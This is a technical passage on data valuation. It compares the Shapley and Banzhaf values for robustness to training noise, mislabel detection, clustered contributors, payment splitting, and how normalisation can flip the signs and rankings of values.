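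Wang and Jia give several reasons for assuming the worst case. The validation loss follows a distribution with no usable formula, even when gradient descent fits a single slope from a random starting point. Nobody can measure the noise for every coalition. Hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate attacks can also change the scores. They acknowledge that the worst case is probably too strict when the source of the noise is known.

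### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The best-known evidence for the Banzhaf value comes from an experiment on 2,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs. Wang and Jia flipped the labels of 10% of the images, drew 50,000 coalitions for each value, and trained a small neural network on each coalition with five different random seeds. This gave five sets of values that differed only because of training noise.

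| Value | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

For leave-one-out and Shapley, fewer than 10% of the images ranked in the top half stayed there in all five runs. Random rankings would give about 6%.

The experiment compares two estimators as well as two values, because according to the appendix, it used permutation sampling for the Shapley values and MSR for the Banzhaf values. With 2,000 images, 50,000 coalitions are enough for only 25 permutation passes. By the formulas from the previous section, training noise alone gives each Shapley estimate a standard error of about 0.28σ, compared with 0.009σ for MSR. Wang and Jia note that their results depend on the estimators, and say they used the best-known one for each value.

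Newer Shapley estimators that reuse every coalition, like the regression-adjusted one in the previous section, could reduce the standard error from training noise to about 0.018σ for the same number of models. This is one sixteenth of the error with permutation sampling and twice the error with MSR. The correlation of 0.038 therefore mostly reflects the use of permutation sampling with 25 passes. A fair test would estimate Shapley and Banzhaf values with estimators that reuse every coalition, ideally from the same trained models.

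The Banzhaf correlation may also be somewhat inflated. All five runs used the same coalitions, so any error from sampling those coalitions was the same in every run and counted as agreement. If all images had equal Banzhaf values, and the expected score varied as much between coalitions as the actual score varied between seeds, the five rankings would still have a correlation of about 0.5. Reusing coalitions is a sensible way to isolate training noise, but a high correlation doesn't show that the ranking is right.

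The Banzhaf ranking was also the most stable in a follow-up test on 200 and 500 examples. But that test used 2,000 coalitions, which is only ten permutation passes for 200 examples and four for 500, so it has the same problem.

The cleanest evidence comes from a much smaller test, which used the ten synthetic points on which Wang and Jia had tested MSR. They added random noise to all 1,024 scores and computed the values exactly, without an estimator. Li and Yu cite the test as confirmation that the Banzhaf value is the most robust against this type of noise. It is more robust because the noise in value(i) − value(j) is smaller. With ten players, the formula for this difference gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.09σ for Banzhaf, 0.24σ for Shapley and 1.4σ for leave-one-out. So the Banzhaf value has an advantage that doesn't depend on the estimator, but 0.24 against 0.09 is a far smaller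 gap than 0.856 against 0.038 suggests.

### Finding mislabelled examples

A stable ranking is useful only if it is also informative. Wang and Jia tested this by flipping 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagging the 10% of examples with the lowest values. They measured the F1 score, which here equals the share of mislabelled examples found, because the number flagged equals the number mislabelled. Random flagging would score 0.10.

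Each value had a budget of 100,000 coalitions. That is enough for 50 permutation passes on the image datasets, which have 2,000 examples, and 500 on the smaller ones, which have 200.

| Dataset | Examples | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 0.193 | 0.135 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,000 | 0.156 | 0.135 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.152 |
| Apsfail | 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Vehicle | 200 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
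| 2DPlanes | 200 | 0.422 | 0.512 |
| Wind | 200 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Fraud | 200 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Banzhaf leads on all three image datasets, but both methods find few of the mislabelled images. On the nine datasets with 200 examples, Shapley and Banzhaf each do better on four and tie on one. We would expect roughly this pattern if much of Banzhaf's lead came from the estimator, since permutation sampling gets relatively worse as the number of training examples grows. The pattern is only suggestive, because the image datasets differ from the others in more than size.

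In a second application, Wang and Jia rescaled the values to between 0 and 1 and used them as weights, so that a network saw high-value examples more often in training. Banzhaf weights gave at least as high a test accuracy as Shapley weights on all 13 datasets, but the difference was usually about one percentage point or less. On MNIST, accuracy was 0.745 with Banzhaf weights and 0.740 with Shapley weights, with standard errors of nearly 0.03.

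The better method can also differ between the two applications, because finding the worst tenth of the data is a different task from giving every example a sensible weight. On Fraud, the Shapley values found more of the mislabelled examples, but training with Shapley weights gave an accuracy of 0.899, compared with 0.923 for Banzhaf weights and 0.906 for equal weights.

### Noise with a known structure

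Li and Yu replace the worst case with a noise model they call Kronecker noise. Each example has two random factors, one for when it is in the coalition and one for when it is out, with variances v_in and v_out and covariance c. The noise in U(S) is the product of the factors that apply, one per example. For a coalition of size s among n examples, the noise variance is v_in^s · v_out^(n−s), so it rises or falls steadily with size.

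They define the most robust semivalue as the one that minimises the total uncertainty of all the values together, measured by the determinant of their covariance matrix. If c is smaller than both variances, the answer is always a weighted Banzhaf value, and its joining probability is

w = (v_out − c)/(v_out + v_in − 2c).

If the two variances are equal, w is 0.5, which is the ordinary Banzhaf value. If small coalitions have noisier scores, v_out is larger than v_in and w rises above 0.5, which gives larger coalitions more weight. For example, v_out = 1.5, v_in = 0.5 and c = 0 give w = 0.75.

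With ten training examples and artificial noise of this form, the formula predicted well which value would be most robust, and it was not always the ordinary Banzhaf value. Li and Yu also fitted the model to real training noise on two datasets, and the predicted values again did best. But the fitted w was 0.526 and 0.534, close to the 0.5 that gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, so the real-noise tests can hardly distinguish the two.

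The product form makes the mathematics tractable, but real noise is unlikely to follow it closely, and Li and Yu call it idealised. Their criterion also measures only the noise, not the size of the true gaps between examples, so a value that barely responded to the data would score very well.

### A larger comparison

Li and Yu also compared the values on 20 datasets with 1,000 examples each (2,000 for the two image datasets), with 20% of the labels flipped. They gave each estimator 400,000 evaluations and repeated everything with ten seeds. They tried weighted Banzhaf values with w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. The table shows four of the datasets. Stability is the average rank correlation between seeds, and detection is the F1 score for finding flipped labels, where chance gives 0.20.

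| Dataset | Most stable w | Stability, Banzhaf | Stability, Shapley | Best w for detection | Detection, Banzhaf | Detection, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.581 | 0.011 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.229 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.197 | 0.05 | 0.467 | 0.336 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.588 | 0.325 | 0.05 | 0.382 | 0.376 |
| Wind | 0.00 | 0.720 | 0.116 | 0.05 | 0.618 | 0.359 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value was far more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, and it found more flipped labels on 18. But it was the most stable weighted Banzhaf value on only one, Letter. The most stable w was not the best for detecting flipped labels on any dataset.

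For detecting mislabelled examples, w = 0.05 was best on 13 of the 20 datasets. With 1,000 examples, that gives coalitions of about 50, which fits Kwon and Zou's finding that small coalitions best separate clean from mislabelled examples. Li and Yu chose the best w after seeing the results, which somewhat exaggerates its lead over the ordinary Banzhaf value. They conclude that no semivalue is best everywhere.

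The result on Wind reverses Wang and Jia's, where the Shapley value found 57% of the mislabelled examples and the Banzhaf value only 36%. Li and Yu used five times as many examples, a simpler model and more flipped labels, so it's hard to name one cause. They also estimated Shapley values by permutation sampling with about 400 passes, compared with Wang and Jia's 500, although their values were probably several times smaller because there were more examples. The estimator may therefore again explain some of the reversal.

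### Changes that averaging can't remove

More recent work has mostly kept the seed fixed and tested whether rankings stay similar when the model is scored differently. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked 100 examples from each of eight datasets, once using accuracy and once using the F1 score. Both are reasonable scores for the same task, so one would hope for similar rankings.

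| Dataset | Rank correlation, Shapley | Rank correlation, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

The Banzhaf ranking was more stable on seven of the eight datasets, all except Pol. On Credit, changing the score nearly reversed the Shapley ranking. Tamine and colleagues explain these differences by coalition size. On Titanic, the performance measures agree most about an example's contribution to middle-sized coalitions, which have nearly all the Banzhaf weight. On Breast they agree at every size, so the choice of semivalue hardly matters.

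This partly conflicts with Diehl and Wilson, who found the two rankings about equally unstable under some changes to the score. They also tested a filter that removes the lowest-ranked 10% of a dataset. Switching between defensible scores moved 2% to 5% of all examples in or out of the removed group. Training more models would not settle such cases, because the disagreement is about what the model should be good at.

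The data can also vary. In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) consider hospitals that each send a new random batch of 500 patient records whenever a buyer asks. A hospital's Shapley value then differs from one purchase to the next even if training is deterministic, so Jia and Pei estimate its variance as well as its mean.

### Can the values choose a good training set?

Even exact, noise-free values may fail at picking the best subset of the data to train on, a task people often use them for. In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that if the utility can be any function, no rule that uses only the Shapley values can guarantee a better choice between two subsets than guessing.

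The reason is that many utilities have the same Shapley values. In their example, three participants, such as hospitals or companies, each hold data, and the validation set covers sources A, B and C equally. In the first case, each participant holds data from a different source, so any two together score 2/3. In the second case, participants 1 and 2 each hold data from A and B, and participant 3 holds data from C. Participants 1 and 2 together then score 2/3, but 1 and 3 together score 1. All the Shapley and Banzhaf values are 1/3 in both cases, so they can't show that 1 and 3 are a better pair than 1 and 2 in the second case. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to Banzhaf and leave-one-out values.

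This is another worst-case result, and it allows utilities that no learning algorithm would produce. Wang and colleagues also identify cases where selection works. Suppose a dataset contains k clean examples and some bad ones, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers the score. Then the k examples with the highest Shapley values are the best training set of that size. The formula for value(i) − value(j) implies that every semivalue ranks the clean examples at least as high as the bad ones here, so the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf depends on noise and compute.

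Selecting examples by Shapley value is also optimal if the utility is an increasing function of a sum of fixed scores, one for each example. Wang and colleagues turn this into a practical check by fitting a function of this form to the utility and measuring how good the fit is. In their experiments, the quality of the fit was strongly related to how well selection by Shapley value worked.

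## What changes when whole clusters of data are valued instead of single examples?

So far the players have mostly been single training examples, but we can also group the examples into K clusters and treat each cluster as one player. Each evaluation then trains a model on all the data in some set of clusters. Game theorists call this the quotient game. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which the value of a set of clusters is the value of all their members together. The Shapley and Banzhaf formulas stay the same, with K in place of n.

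### Forming the clusters

Burnat and Davidson first choose a unit, which can be an example, a document, a file or a batch. They then link any two units that seem to be the same thing, based on an exact match, a record of a common source, or similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the content). Each connected group of units is a cluster.

If x matches y and y matches z, all three end up in one cluster even if x and z look nothing alike. Such chains were the main danger in the experiments because a match between two examples joined the accounts that submitted them. Four contributors with 50 examples each have 15,000 pairs of examples from different contributors. If one pair in a thousand matched by accident, there would be about 15 false links, probably enough to merge all four contributors.

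If the similarity threshold is too strict, altered copies no longer match the original. Burnat and Davidson estimated the usable range of thresholds for cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. They made near-copies by adding random noise to the embeddings.

| Dataset | Lowest usable threshold | Highest usable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
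| STL-10 (images) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| AG News (text) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (text) | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The usable range of thresholds has a lower limit, above which fewer than 10% of clusters mix contributors in a simulation, and an upper limit, below which at least 90% of the noisy copies still match. A threshold of 0.95 works for the images but fails for the text, because the image embeddings are about 28 times as long, so the same noise hardly changes their direction. The range for STL-10 was computed before the test and predicted the results fairly well. Clustering worked from 0.80 upwards and failed at 0.75. But real paraphrases aren't random noise, so anyone using this method would have to estimate the range again for the copies they expect.

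### What a representative does

Putting ten copies of an example in one cluster doesn't stop the model from training on that example ten times. Burnat and Davidson therefore replace each cluster with a representative before training. They list four kinds:

- one copy of each group of identical units;
- a fixed number of units per cluster, such as the most central ones;
- all the units, with their training weights scaled down to a fixed total per cluster;
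- only the units that come from the recorded original source.

The value of a set of clusters Q is then U(representatives of the clusters in Q) − U(∅).

Representatives also change the data the model learns from. If they change each coalition's score by at most Δ, they change each cluster's semivalue by at most 2Δ, because every marginal contribution is a difference between two scores. Burnat and Davidson use representatives only to calculate payments. If the buyer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the ten copies still count ten times.

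### When to evaluate every coalition

With only a few clusters, computing exact values can take fewer evaluations than sampling. Six clusters form 64 coalitions, and evaluating each coalition once gives the exact Shapley and Banzhaf values of every cluster from the same 64 models. In comparison, R permutation passes over K clusters take about RK evaluations, and paired subset sampling with R samples per cluster takes 2RK. With K = 6 and R = 256, the number of passes in Burnat and Davidson's main experiment, that is 1,536 and 3,072 evaluations.

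| Clusters K | All coalitions | 256 permutation passes | Paired sampling, R = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1,536 | 3,072 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 2,816 | 5,632 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 3,328 | 6,656 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,120 | 10,240 |

At R = 256, enumeration takes fewer evaluations than permutation sampling up to K = 11, and fewer than paired sampling up to K = 12. Burnat and Davidson's software enumerates by default only up to K = 4, which seems far too low. Their main experiment had eight contributors, and ten accounts when one of them posed as three. Enumeration would then have needed 1,024 evaluations for exact values, instead of 2,560 for approximate ones.

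Six clusters have only 64 possible subsets, so a program that stores every score trains at most 64 models, however many passes it makes. Once it has all 64 scores, it can compute the exact values and doesn't need to average over random orders.

Training noise doesn't change this conclusion. With six clusters, 1,536 evaluations are enough to train about 24 models on each coalition and average their scores. The standard error of a Shapley value is then about 0.07σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. With 256 permutation passes, the standard error is about 0.085σ, plus the error from sampling the orders.

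### The learning curve with 50 clusters

Beyond about a dozen clusters, sampling is necessary again, but MSR has a smaller advantage over permutation sampling than it does with single examples. When scores differ only through training noise, the variance of permutation sampling is K/2 times that of MSR, where K is the number of examples or clusters being valued. The factor is 500 for 1,000 single examples and 25 for 50 clusters.

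The values also grow. Take the earlier learning curve, U(s) = 0.9 − 0.4/√(s+1) with training noise of 0.01, and sort the 1,000 examples into 50 interchangeable clusters of 20. The table shows how many evaluations bring the standard error down to the size of the average value:

| | 1,000 examples | 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Average Shapley value | 0.00039 | 0.0077 |
| Average Banzhaf value | 0.000018 | 0.00037 |
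| Evaluations, permutation sampling | 1.5 million | 1,800 |
| Evaluations, MSR | 1.25 million | 3,000 |
| Evaluations, paired sampling | 1.25 billion | 145,000 |

MSR needs about 400 times fewer evaluations for clusters than for single examples, entirely because the values are about 20 times larger. Permutation sampling gets the same reduction, and a further factor of 20 because each pass is shorter. However, its credits also vary more, which increases the number of evaluations it needs by almost a factor of ten. The first cluster in an order gets a credit of about 0.31, while the average credit is 0.0077. This variation accounts for 90% of the variance, and training noise for the other 10%.

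With 50 clusters, 1,800 evaluations allow only 36 passes, so about half the clusters never come first. A better method is to draw one random order and rotate it 50 times, so that each cluster occupies each position once. This takes 2,500 evaluations. If the clusters were interchangeable, only training noise would remain, and the standard error would be 0.002, compared with 0.0065 for 50 independent orders. Real clusters differ from one another, so the gain would be smaller.

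Without rotation, bringing the error down to a tenth of the value takes about 180,000 evaluations for permutation sampling and 300,000 for MSR.

### A test with different sample budgets

Burnat and Davidson tested how the number of passes affects Shapley payments. They used logistic regression on a synthetic classification task with eight contributors, each supplying 60 examples. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated payments and reference payments calculated with 1,024 passes.

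| Players | 64 passes | 1,024 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts as submitted | 0.200 | 0.149 |
| Ideal clusters, one per true owner | about 0.015 | about 0.015 |

Burnat and Davidson conclude that perfect clustering removes most of the sampling noise because it reduces the number of players, but the results fit this explanation poorly. If the error came from sampling, 16 times as many passes should have cut the distance from 0.200 to about 0.07, even allowing for noise in the reference. The distance of 0.015 for perfect clusters doesn't shrink with more passes either. Most of the gap between 0.149 and 0.015 therefore probably comes from something other than the sampled orders, such as a difference between the games. Extra passes do seem a poor use of compute here, since going beyond 256 reduced the distance by less than 0.02.

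### Runtimes, and when clustering doesn't help

With four contributors and 50 examples each, an experiment took well under a minute on an ordinary processor. Honest contributors formed four clusters, so a pass took 50 times fewer evaluations than one over 200 single examples. With eight contributors and 100 examples each, one run on news articles took 2 hours 19 minutes, and the same run on images did not finish in four hours. Tests with 12 contributors exceeded a two-hour limit because the software enumerated all the coalitions, of which there are 4,096 for 12 accounts and 16,384 if one contributor poses as three.

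Clustering saves little computation if nearly every unit is unique. Suppose eight contributors each submit 100 different examples and the unit is a single example. That makes 800 clusters, so 256 passes take 204,800 evaluations. Treating each contributor as one player would take 256 evaluations and give exact values. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their experiments don't show the method scales to this case. They suggest larger units, valuation in stages, or a substitute for the utility that takes less computation.

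### A cluster is not worth the sum of its members

Suppose a training set consists of an example a, an exact copy a′, and a different example b. Either a or b alone raises accuracy by 0.20, the two together raise it by 0.30, and the copy adds nothing if a is already there.

| | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| a and a′ valued separately, then added | 0.0833 + 0.0833 = 0.1667 | 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.15 |
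| a and a′ valued as one cluster | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Shapley totals differ because a single copy arrives before b in half of the orders, while at least one of two copies does in two thirds. The first copy to arrive earns 0.20 if b isn't there yet and 0.10 if it is. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that copying never lowers a player's Shapley total if returns diminish and copies are redundant.

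The Banzhaf totals agree because the Banzhaf value has 2-efficiency, which means that a player made by merging two others is always worth the sum of the two. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* notes that it is the only semivalue with this property. 2-efficiency applies only to merging two players at a time. With three copies of a, each has a Banzhaf value of 0.0375, for a total of 0.1125, but the cluster is still worth 0.15.

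*Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) derives a formula for a simple case where each cluster adds a fixed amount u as soon as one of its members is present. In a cluster of m members, each has a Shapley value of u/m and a raw Banzhaf value of u/2^(m−1). With 20 members, each member's Banzhaf value is about 500,000 times smaller than the cluster's. That is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of evaluations, though the cluster's own value may be easy to estimate.

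If all clusters add the same amount, pruning a dataset by lowest value removes members of large clusters first, until a whole cluster disappears and accuracy drops sharply. Brajovic and colleagues compared pruning by Banzhaf value with random pruning on six datasets, and random pruning gave higher accuracy on four of them when 30% of the data was left. Valuing clusters and keeping at least one member of each would avoid losing whole clusters.

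Overlap between clusters causes a milder version of the same problem. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) uses permutation sampling to estimate Shapley values for groups of clients in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. It argues that a group gets a value near zero if other groups already provide the same information, but the group's contribution is near zero only in the orders where those other groups come first. Two groups with identical information each come first half the time, so each gets half the credit.

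### Dividing a cluster's value among its members

If several contributors have data in the same cluster, a rule has to split its value between them. Burnat and Davidson compare three:

- Equal shares for every account in the cluster. A contributor with one of two accounts has a share of 1/2, and opening two more accounts raises it to 3/4.
- Shares in proportion to the number of units left after collapsing duplicates. This needs a fixed rule for who owns a unit that several accounts submitted.
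- Shares in proportion to what each true owner contributed, which requires reliable ownership records.

The rule for splitting a cluster's payment matters a lot when clusters wrongly merge different contributors. In a test with a false-merge rate of 20%, a contributor who submitted near-copies through extra accounts received 1.80 times its honest payment under equal shares and 1.38 times under either of the other two rules. Burnat and Davidson prefer counting units, provided the counts are well defined and attackers can't change them.

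All three rules ignore how useful each member's data is. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, accounts for this. It orders the clusters at random, orders the members within each cluster at random, and credits each member with the change in utility when it joins. The members' Owen values sum exactly to the cluster's Shapley value, a known result that He and colleagues restate.

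In the three-example game from the first section, suppose a and c form a cluster and b is on its own. The cluster's Shapley value is 0.12. Splitting it equally gives 0.06 each to a and c, but the Owen value assigns 0.13 to a and −0.01 to c, which fits the fact that c usually lowers accuracy when it joins others. For the Owen value, each pass must again add the examples one at a time, so a pass over 50 clusters of 20 examples takes 1,000 evaluations instead of 50.

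Owen also defined a Banzhaf version, the Banzhaf–Owen value, which *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) uses to rank input features when related features are grouped. In clusters of three or more, the members' values may not add up to the cluster's Banzhaf value, so making them match would require another rescaling.

### Adding up the members' values

One can also define a group's value as the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* proposes this rule and proves that it is the only one that satisfies the four Shapley axioms, adapted to groups, and a fifth called faithfulness, which requires that a group's value not depend on how the other examples are grouped.

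Valuing each group as one player violates faithfulness. In the three-example game, b has a Shapley value of 0.1533 when all three examples are separate players. If a and c are merged into one player, b's value rises to 0.20 and the merged group gets 0.12, although the data is the same. Under the summing rule, which adds the members' individual values, b keeps 0.1533 and the group gets 0.1667.

The same thing happens with real data. The researchers grouped 442 diabetes patients in seven ways, by sex, age, body mass index and combinations of these, which gave between 2 and 18 groups. When each group was one player, each of the three age bands was the most valuable under at least one grouping. When values were summed instead, the youngest band was always the most valuable.

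Summing the values of the individual examples seems clearly better when the grouping is arbitrary, as it is here. But if a hospital will only sell its records as a whole, no coalition can contain just half of them, so the quotient game, which treats each cluster as a single player, describes the buyer's choices better.

Summing also takes more compute, because the errors in the members' separate estimates accumulate. The researchers instead use the fact that a coalition's weight in the group's total depends only on its size and how many group members it contains. In large random coalitions, the group's share is almost always close to its share of the whole dataset. They therefore build large coalitions with that typical mix, add either a group member or an outsider to each, and average the difference in score. For small coalitions, they sample every possible mix directly.

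If the utility is smooth enough, the number of evaluations needed to estimate one group's value directly grows like n(log n)³, compared with n² for adding up separate estimates for its members. In tests with 64 to 256 players and 20,000 evaluations, the direct method had the lowest average error of the eight methods compared. Those tests used a formula as the utility and involved no model training. The direct method also needs at least two evaluations for each coalition size, or about 2,000 for 1,000 examples. Valuing four groups as single players takes 16 evaluations, one for each possible coalition.

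Summing values doesn't protect against copying, since each copy is a player with its own Shapley value. In the example with a and a′, the copy raises the owner's total from 0.15 to 0.1667. The researchers leave this problem open. Burnat and Davidson suggest first collapsing copies into clusters, then computing each cluster's Shapley value and paying each contributor the sum over its own clusters. A cluster with several owners still needs one of the rules for dividing its value.

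## When is a value negative, and does normalising change its sign?

A semivalue's weights are never negative, so the value can be negative only if adding the player lowers the score of at least one coalition. If the utility is monotone, every semivalue is therefore zero or positive. The Shapley and Banzhaf values put positive weight on every coalition, so in a monotone game they are zero only for a player that never changes any score.

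Accuracy isn't monotone, because adding some data makes a model worse. Shapley and Banzhaf values can therefore be negative, and the two can have opposite signs for the same data. Normalising the Banzhaf values usually doesn't change their signs, but in some games it reverses all of them.

### Data that lowers accuracy

Wrong labels are the most obvious cause of negative values. Ghorbani and Zou show three mislabelled flower photographs with Shapley values between −0.0039 and −0.0049. They also added noise to photographs of dogs and fish. Among the images they show, one with light noise has a value of 0.0015 and one with heavy noise has a value of −0.0012.

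Correctly labelled data can also do harm if the dataset already has too much of the same kind. Ghorbani and Zou trained a gender classifier on face photographs, 21% of them of women, and valued the photographs by accuracy on a more balanced set. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man. They also valued British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was clearly negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed people did not differ significantly. They suggest that such differences from the whole population explain the negative value.

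Harmful data doesn't always get a negative value, especially when the player is a whole contributor. In a test by Burnat and Davidson, one of eight contributors flipped some of its labels. It still received 57% of the payment it would have received for honest data under the Shapley value, and 20% under the raw Banzhaf value, probably because its remaining good examples outweighed the bad ones.

Tian and colleagues found that, for a single validation example, a training example almost always either never spoils the prediction or never improves it. Its nonzero marginal contributions then all have the same sign, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values do too. But accuracy is an average over many validation examples, and a training example can help on some and hurt on others. The sign of its value then depends on which validation examples the analyst chose and on how the semivalue weights the help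 and the harm.

### Opposite signs from the same scores

Example c in the three-example game has a Shapley value of +0.0133 and a raw Banzhaf value of −0.01. Its average changes at sizes 0, 1 and 2 are +0.10, −0.08 and +0.02. Suppose a semivalue gives a total weight w to coalitions of size 1 and splits the rest equally between sizes 0 and 2. The value of c is then

0.06·(1 − w) − 0.08·w,

which is negative once w exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. The Shapley value has w = 1/3 and the Banzhaf value has w = 1/2, so they fall on either side of the line. Neither sign is a mistake, since c helps when there is no other data and does harm when there is one other example.

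The disagreement can be more extreme with many players. For instance, one of 1,000 training examples might raise accuracy by 0.06 when added to fewer than ten others and lower it by 0.0005 when added to ten or more. Its Shapley value is 0.01 · 0.06 − 0.99 · 0.0005, or about +0.0001, although it lowers accuracy at 99% of coalition sizes. Its Banzhaf value is −0.0005.

The score of the empty coalition matters for the same reason. Setting U(∅) to zero when random guessing would score 0.50 adds 0.0005 to every Shapley value in a dataset of 1,000, enough to change the values of many mildly harmful examples from negative to positive. Each Banzhaf value would rise by only 0.50/2^999.

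### The Banzhaf value as a covariance

To see what normalising does to the signs, it helps to write the raw Banzhaf value as a covariance. Draw a coalition S uniformly at random from all 2^n, and let X be 1 if player i is in S and 0 if not. Write A for the mean score of the coalitions with i and B for the mean score of those without. Since X is 1 half the time,

Cov(X, U(S)) = ½·A − ½·(½·A + ½·B) = ¼·(A − B).

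The raw Banzhaf value is A − B, as the estimator that reuses every coalition (MSR) relies on, so

Banzhaf value of i = 4·Cov(i is in S, U(S)).

The Banzhaf value of i is the mean score of the subsets that contain i minus the mean score of those that don't, so it is negative exactly when the first mean is lower. *Kernel Banzhaf* contains this formula, in different notation, as a step in a proof, and it holds for any utility. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives an equivalent description, in which the Banzhaf values are the coefficients, apart from the intercept, of an additive function fitted to all 2^n scores by ordinary least squares.

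Adding up the n indicators gives the size of the coalition, and covariances add, so

sum of all raw Banzhaf values = 4·Cov(|S|, U(S)).

In the three-example game, the covariance between size and score is 0.0625, and four times that is 0.25, which equals the sum of the three values.

The variance of |S| is n/4, so dividing the sum by n gives Cov(|S|, U)/Var(|S|), the slope of the best-fit line through a plot of score against coalition size. The average raw Banzhaf value is therefore the slope of the learning curve at the middle sizes, where most random coalitions fall.

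### When normalising reverses the signs

The normalising factor, v(N) divided by the sum of the raw values, is therefore

F = v(N) / [4·Cov(|S|, U(S))].

If v(N) and the covariance have the same sign, F is positive and every value keeps its sign. In the three-example game, F is 1.28, so the value of c goes from −0.01 to −0.0128. If v(N) and the covariance have opposite signs, F is negative and every sign flips.

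A small symmetric game shows the flip. Suppose any one of three examples raises the score by 0.3 above the score with no data, but any two together, or all three, raise it by only 0.1:

| Others already in the coalition | Change when an example joins | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each raw Banzhaf value is 0.075 − 0.1 + 0 = −0.025, and the three add up to −0.075. Dividing v(N) = 0.1 by this sum gives F = −4/3, so each normalised value is +0.033. The Shapley values are also +0.033, because by symmetry each example gets a third of v(N).

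Raw Banzhaf values can be negative while the normalised ones are not, but only under narrow conditions. Normalising keeps every sign if F is positive and reverses every sign if F is negative. When v(N) isn't zero, it therefore removes all the negative values only if no raw value is positive and v(N) is above zero. This requires a learning curve that rises overall but falls in the middle. Ordinary linear regression can produce one, because its test error often peaks when the number of records is close to the number of input variables. With 1,000 records and 550 variables, adding records to a coalition of around 500 can make the model worse, even though training on the full dataset is much better than training on none.

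When Burnat and Davidson warn that normalising can change a sign, they mean the sign of the gain from splitting one contributor into several, not the sign of a value. That gain is a difference between two payments, so it can be negative even if every value is positive.

### A flip also reverses the ranking

When normalising multiplies the values by a negative number, it reverses their order. Suppose one of the three examples adds an extra 0.01 to the score of every coalition that contains it. Its raw Banzhaf value is then −0.015 and the others have −0.025 each, so it ranks first, as it does under the Shapley value (0.043 against 0.033). After normalising, it has 0.025 and the others have 0.042 each, so the best example ranks last and receives the smallest payment.

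If the raw values nearly cancel, F becomes very large. The table keeps the same small advantage and varies only how much two examples achieve together, before the extra 0.01:

| Gain of two examples together | Sum of raw values | F | Better example, raw | Others, raw | Better example, normalised | Others, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.065 | −1.7 | −0.015 | −0.025 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
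| 0.18 | −0.005 | −22 | 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.19 | 0.0025 | 44 | 0.0075 | −0.0025 | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.085 | 1.3 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

One score level differs by 0.01 between the second and third rows, and training noise could easily cause a difference that small. The better example's raw value rises by 0.0025, but its normalised value goes from −0.11 to 0.33, three times the total of 0.11 that normalising is meant to divide among the examples.

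Burnat and Davidson's guarantees for raw payments hold for normalised payments only under extra assumptions, including a positive lower limit on the sum of the raw scores. Part of their bound on the change in a normalised payment grows with the inverse square of that limit. Anyone who pays by normalised Banzhaf values should first check that the sum is well above zero.

### Other things people call normalising

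People also use the word for operations that treat zero quite differently.

Rescaling values to [0, 1], as Wang and Jia did to get training weights, usually means subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range. This keeps the ranking but gives the lowest example zero even if it is helpful. In the three-example game, c gets zero under both the Shapley and the Banzhaf value, although its Shapley value is positive. Nobody can tell from the rescaled values alone which examples were harmful.

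Clipping replaces each negative value with zero, so that no contributor has to pay for having submitted data. Harmful and useless examples then both have a value of zero. The clipped values also no longer add up to v(N), so dividing the budget in proportion to them requires another rescaling.

Clipping each marginal contribution before averaging gives different results. Liu (2020), in *Absolute Shapley Value*, compares the ordinary Shapley value with two alternatives, one that replaces negative marginal contributions with zero and one that takes their absolute values. Logistic regression trained on 35 examples from a small dataset of iris flowers reached 100% accuracy whether the examples had the highest or the lowest ordinary Shapley values, but only 60% when they had the lowest absolute Shapley values. Liu concludes that the absolute version measures importance better. That may be right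 if importance means having any large effect, but a badly mislabelled example would also score highly.

Both alternatives also give positive values to examples that have no effect, because of training noise. Suppose an example has no effect and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01. Clipping negative marginal contributions to zero gives the example an average value of 0.0056, and taking absolute values gives it 0.011. In the earlier illustration of a learning curve with 1,000 examples, the average Shapley value was only 0.00039.

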